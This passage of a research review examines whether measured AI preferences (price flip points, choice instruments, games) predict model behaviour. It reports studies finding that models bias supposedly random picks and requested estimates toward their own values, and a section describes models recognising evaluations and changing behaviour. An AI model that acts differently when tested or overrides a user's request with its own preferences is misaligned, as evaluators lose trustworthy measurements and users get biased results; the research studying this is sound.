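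| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Significant differences | Opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

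The formats often disagree, but they rarely lead to a different choice. The errors for hotels look far worse than the others, partly because the test was harder. Each hotel fit used only three values, one per room, to account for 23 average answers, while each flight fit used 19 values for 38 answers and could accommodate more of the inconsistency. The hotel offers were also more extreme and included a half-star room at $1,000 a night.

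Qwen had the largest hotel error but the fewest significant differences. Its answers probably varied more from run to run, which makes a real disagreement harder to detect. A low count of significant differences is therefore not evidence of consistency.

Small errors can also add up when a researcher compares two distant options through a chain of intermediate ones. Ford and colleagues tested this with four gradual changes in flight time or apartment size. When they split a change into two steps, the sum of the steps differed from the direct answer by 0.5% to 8.3% of the price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, the difference was 10.5% to 36.2%. Four changes are too few to establish a general rule, but similar errors could affect any exchange rate derived from a chain of flip points.

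The study compared two numerical formats and did not test choices, so a halving search might match either format or neither. The disagreement between the formats shows that they aren't interchangeable. It doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because the study had no human participants and people's stated prices and discount rates also depend on framing.

#### Judging for a user

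A model that judges prices for a user is making a prediction about someone else rather than choosing for itself. One of the descriptions in the study includes the sentence "I'm trying to balance price and travel time" but gives no budget, so the model has to guess one. Each question came in a separate prompt, so the model couldn't see its earlier guesses. If it imagined a student in one prompt and a consultant in another, its answers would conflict even if it had a stable view of each person.

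If all of a model's answers fitted one set of values, the model would have a stable picture of the user, but that picture could be wrong and would reveal little about the model's own preferences. Only the user can confirm whether those values are right. Researchers have no such check for the model's own preferences, so they have to rely on consistency and on predictions of behaviour.

The price study is most relevant to experiments in which the model acts for someone, such as the one by Cedro and colleagues on waiting times. It is less relevant to the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues estimated by asking models which outcome they would prefer. A researcher could test how much guessing contributes to the errors by adding a budget and an income to the user's description. If the errors shrank, missing information would be the main cause.

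### From choice instruments to games

Two formats can agree and still fail to predict what a model does. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested prediction directly in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, giving three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) fifteen choice instruments. Some were price lists, in which each row offered the model a choice between a different sum for itself and the same fixed benefit for the environment. In others, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient.

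The same models then played three games with a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed. In each round both players received ten tokens:

- In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
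- In the common-pool game, both players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

The choices also raised or lowered an environmental score, which the prompt reported but which never paid out tokens.

To compare the instruments with the games, Abels and colleagues assumed that a model ranks outcomes by:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + zE

X is the model's own payoff, Y the other person's and E the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and z measure how much money, inequality and the environment count in the model's choices. The altruism share a is the fraction of the money weight placed on the other person's payoff. The researchers estimated the weights and the altruism share once from the instruments and again from each game. They allowed for random errors in both and, in the games, also for poor planning and a habit of repeating the last move.

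The altruism share, a, can make a large difference to behaviour. Suppose each token a model contributes returns 0.7 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner, so the model loses 0.3. If we ignore inequality and the environment, a model with a = 0 should keep all ten tokens. A model with a = 0.5 gives both payoffs equal weight, so each contributed token has a net value of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, and the model should contribute all ten.

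All three models had an a of roughly 0.5 on the instruments, but it was close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also high on the instruments and much lower in the games.

Abels and colleagues also used the instruments' estimates to predict choices in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than predicted, so poor planning can't explain the gap.

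The gap may have causes other than an unstable preference. On the instruments, the environmental benefit was a donation to an organisation with a stated cause or the retirement of carbon permits, while in the games it was an abstract number of units. A model might reasonably value a donation more. The other person also changes, from a passive recipient who depends on the model to a player who can earn tokens too. A fairer comparison would change only the format and keep the goods and the other person the same.

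#### What carried over

Explicit instructions carried over much better than default preferences. When Abels and colleagues told the models what to value, using 23 profiles such as pure self-interest or equal concern for others, the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.83 on the instruments and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. In one exception, models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.945 on the instruments and 0.985 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool game.

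Estimates from one game usually predicted the model's actions in another at least as accurately as a benchmark that used the intended profile and perfect planning. Estimates of the weights on money and the environment also matched better between games than between the instruments and the games.

Part of this success may come from the format. All three games used tokens, a scripted partner and environmental units, and Abels and colleagues carried over the habits and error rates along with the preferences. Still, a measurement from a similar task is a better guide than one from a list of isolated choices. All three models had about 30 billion parameters, and each game had one wording, so larger models or other wordings could give a different result.

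### Better work for a preferred outcome

A model might work harder for outcomes it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this with the fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese text into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country, if the model's entry won.

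Each comparison used two entries that the same model wrote for the same task, one when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and the other when promised one from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which entry was better without seeing the promises.

Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

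Other changes to the prompt did affect the judges' verdicts:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The judges could therefore detect better work, and the models could produce it. The models also did worse work for a harmful cause (last row), so the promised outcome can matter. But many of the less preferred outcomes were still good, such as saving lives in a low-ranked country, and gave the models little reason to write a poor essay.

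The result challenges the use of utilities as a measure of motivation. It is a weaker objection to boundaries, which predict which option a model will pick, not how hard it will work. Similarly, a person who prefers tea to coffee will usually order tea, but probably won't write a better essay when the reward is tea. Most users would also want an assistant to work equally hard whoever benefits.

The paper also summarises earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which similarly found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

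### Preferences that do reach behaviour

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a measured preference can predict behaviour. Its title refers to cases where a model's own values affect its answer against the user's wishes. In one experiment, models rated 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In a separate context, a group of friends who couldn't agree between two of these activities asked the model to pick one completely at random.

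If a model picks activities at random, an activity's rating should not correlate with how often the model picks it. For GPT-5.5, the correlation was 0.82. When the model had a clock it could use as a source of random numbers, the correlation was still 0.53. Models often read the time first and only then decided which digits would mean which activity. A coin-flipping tool, which makes this harder, reduced the correlation to 0.14.

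Most of the models tested showed some bias, although Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not at their highest reasoning setting. A model's ratings may partly reflect what it thinks would be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues found that the model's own ratings usually explained its picks better than its ratings of the users' welfare did, but the two sets of ratings were too closely correlated to rule out this possibility.

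Another experiment tested whether a bet would bias models' estimates. A user asked for an accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell there about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

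The activities experiment is better evidence than the bet that preferences predict behaviour, because the researchers measured the preference first and the behaviour separately. In the bet, they inferred the moral preference partly from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The bias was also at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked, so concern for good causes can't be the whole explanation.

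In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with the writing competition result, but effort had a more direct effect here, because a completed transfer gives the recipient the money, while a better essay only raises the chance that a sponsor will pay for something later.

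These experiments used ratings and inferred values, not flip points, but they show that a preference can affect a model's picks in a different format, even when the user has asked for something else.

#### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with their choices in specific situations. They asked 23 general questions, each paraphrased ten ways, and then presented scenarios that applied the same principle. They measured deviation as the change in how often the model followed the principle, which averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A deviation of 0.37 could mean, for instance, that a model endorsed a principle in 90% of its general answers but followed it in 53% of its choices.

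A model's choice in a specific scenario can differ from its answer to a general question without contradicting it. For example, one general question was whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model took the role of Peter, who earns $80,000, and chose between two women with different looks and incomes. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still choose differently as Peter.

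Another case is easier to understand as a boundary. The general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the scenarios, a self-driving car could save five pedestrians by hitting one person or by hitting two. A model that accepts the first trade and rejects the second hasn't abandoned a principle, because its choice flips between one death and two. Gu and colleagues list such thresholds among the causes of deviation.

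### When the model recognises a test

A measurement can fail to predict how a model behaves with users because the model answers differently when it detects signs of a test.

Anthropic found that in some scenarios its models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, which covers the company's 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic also thinks models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

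How often a model mentions being evaluated also depends on the task. Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in only about 5% of its full reasoning traces on the betting questions. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, an article on the company's 2026 Risk Report, describes Anthropic's concern that models recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

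The effect of test recognition on a boundary depends on when the model recognises the test. If a model always recognises it and becomes more patient, its flip point might fall from $60 to $42 on every run. The estimate would be precise and repeatable but wrong for ordinary use. If every model's flip point shifted by the same proportion, their ranking would stay the same.

The measurement is even less reliable if the model's recognition of a test depends on the amount on offer. A user might ask about a choice between $47 today and $50 later, but few would ask about $925 in 160 days. If the model recognises the test only at the larger sums, part of the search measures its ordinary preference and part measures how it behaves in a test. The flip could then mark the amount at which the model starts to recognise the test, rather than a change in its preference.

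#### One conversation or separate prompts

A model can infer more about the procedure if the earlier questions are in its context. When a search runs within one conversation, that context shows the sums closing in on a value. Cornsweet's listeners worked out his staircase in much the same way. Gu and colleagues warn that a model asked several related questions in one chat tends to adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones. The boundary could then look neat because the model was keeping its answers consistent.

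A visible search can also resemble haggling. Suppose a model would accept $42 in a week instead of $31 today, and the search runs up to $620. The first offer is $325. If the model keeps refusing, the offer rises to $472, $546 and then $583, so a model that expects to receive the final sum has a reason to refuse. Fixed questionnaires don't create this incentive, because the items stay the same whatever the model answers.

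Separate prompts remove both problems because the model answers each question without seeing earlier questions or answers. Ford and colleagues used separate prompts, whereas Abels and colleagues had the models answer each price list as a whole. A single clean switch in a whole list is weaker evidence of a stable boundary, because the model could see all the rows and make its answers consistent.

But a bare request to answer NOW or LATER looks like an experiment even when each question has its own prompt. With separate prompts, the model also has to guess any missing facts afresh each time, as in the price study.

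One way to check whether a model recognises a test is to tell it that it is being evaluated and see whether the boundary moves. Betley and colleagues added such a note to the betting questions, and it reduced the bias on average. If the boundary moves, the model's answers depend on whether it thinks it is in a test. If it doesn't move, the model may have ignored the note or may already have recognised the test. A search inside a realistic task would help to show which.

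### What would show predictive value

The most direct test is to measure a boundary in one format, write down what it predicts for a different task, and then run that task. The second task should involve a choice, because boundaries predict choices, but it shouldn't look like the first. For example, a model running several errands could be booking an appointment on a clinic's website when the clinic offers money for taking a slot an hour later.

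Cedro and colleagues' estimates for a 60-minute wait would give these predictions for three of their models:

| Model | Measured boundary | Offer of €1 | Offer of €5 | Offer of €15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | accept | accept | accept |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | refuse | accept | accept |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | refuse | refuse | accept |

Getting most of the nine predictions right would prove little, because guessing that every model refuses €1 and accepts the larger sums would match seven of them. The boundaries differ from that guess only in predicting that Gemini accepts €1 and Claude refuses €5, so those two predictions matter most. A fixed question about €5 would also have predicted Claude's refusal, but not Gemini's acceptance of €1. A boundary therefore has to predict a model's choices better than both the average model's behaviour and a simpler question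 do.

The boundary should also predict how behaviour changes when the wait changes. If doubling the wait to two hours triples the measured boundary, the sum at which the model accepts in the booking task should roughly triple too. If it doesn't, the two tasks may agree at one hour only by coincidence.

The match doesn't need to be exact. If the amount of money at which each of the three models' choices flips were twice as high in the booking task, the original boundaries would still predict the order of the models and the ratios between their amounts, and a researcher could correct for the doubling.

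Abels and colleagues came closest to this test, but they combined the price lists with their other instruments, so their result doesn't show how well the switch points alone would have predicted behaviour in the games. The switch points would clearly fail the test if all three models accepted the later appointment at about the same sum. The 55-fold difference between Gemini and Claude would then be specific to the original question and wouldn't help anyone choose a booking assistant.
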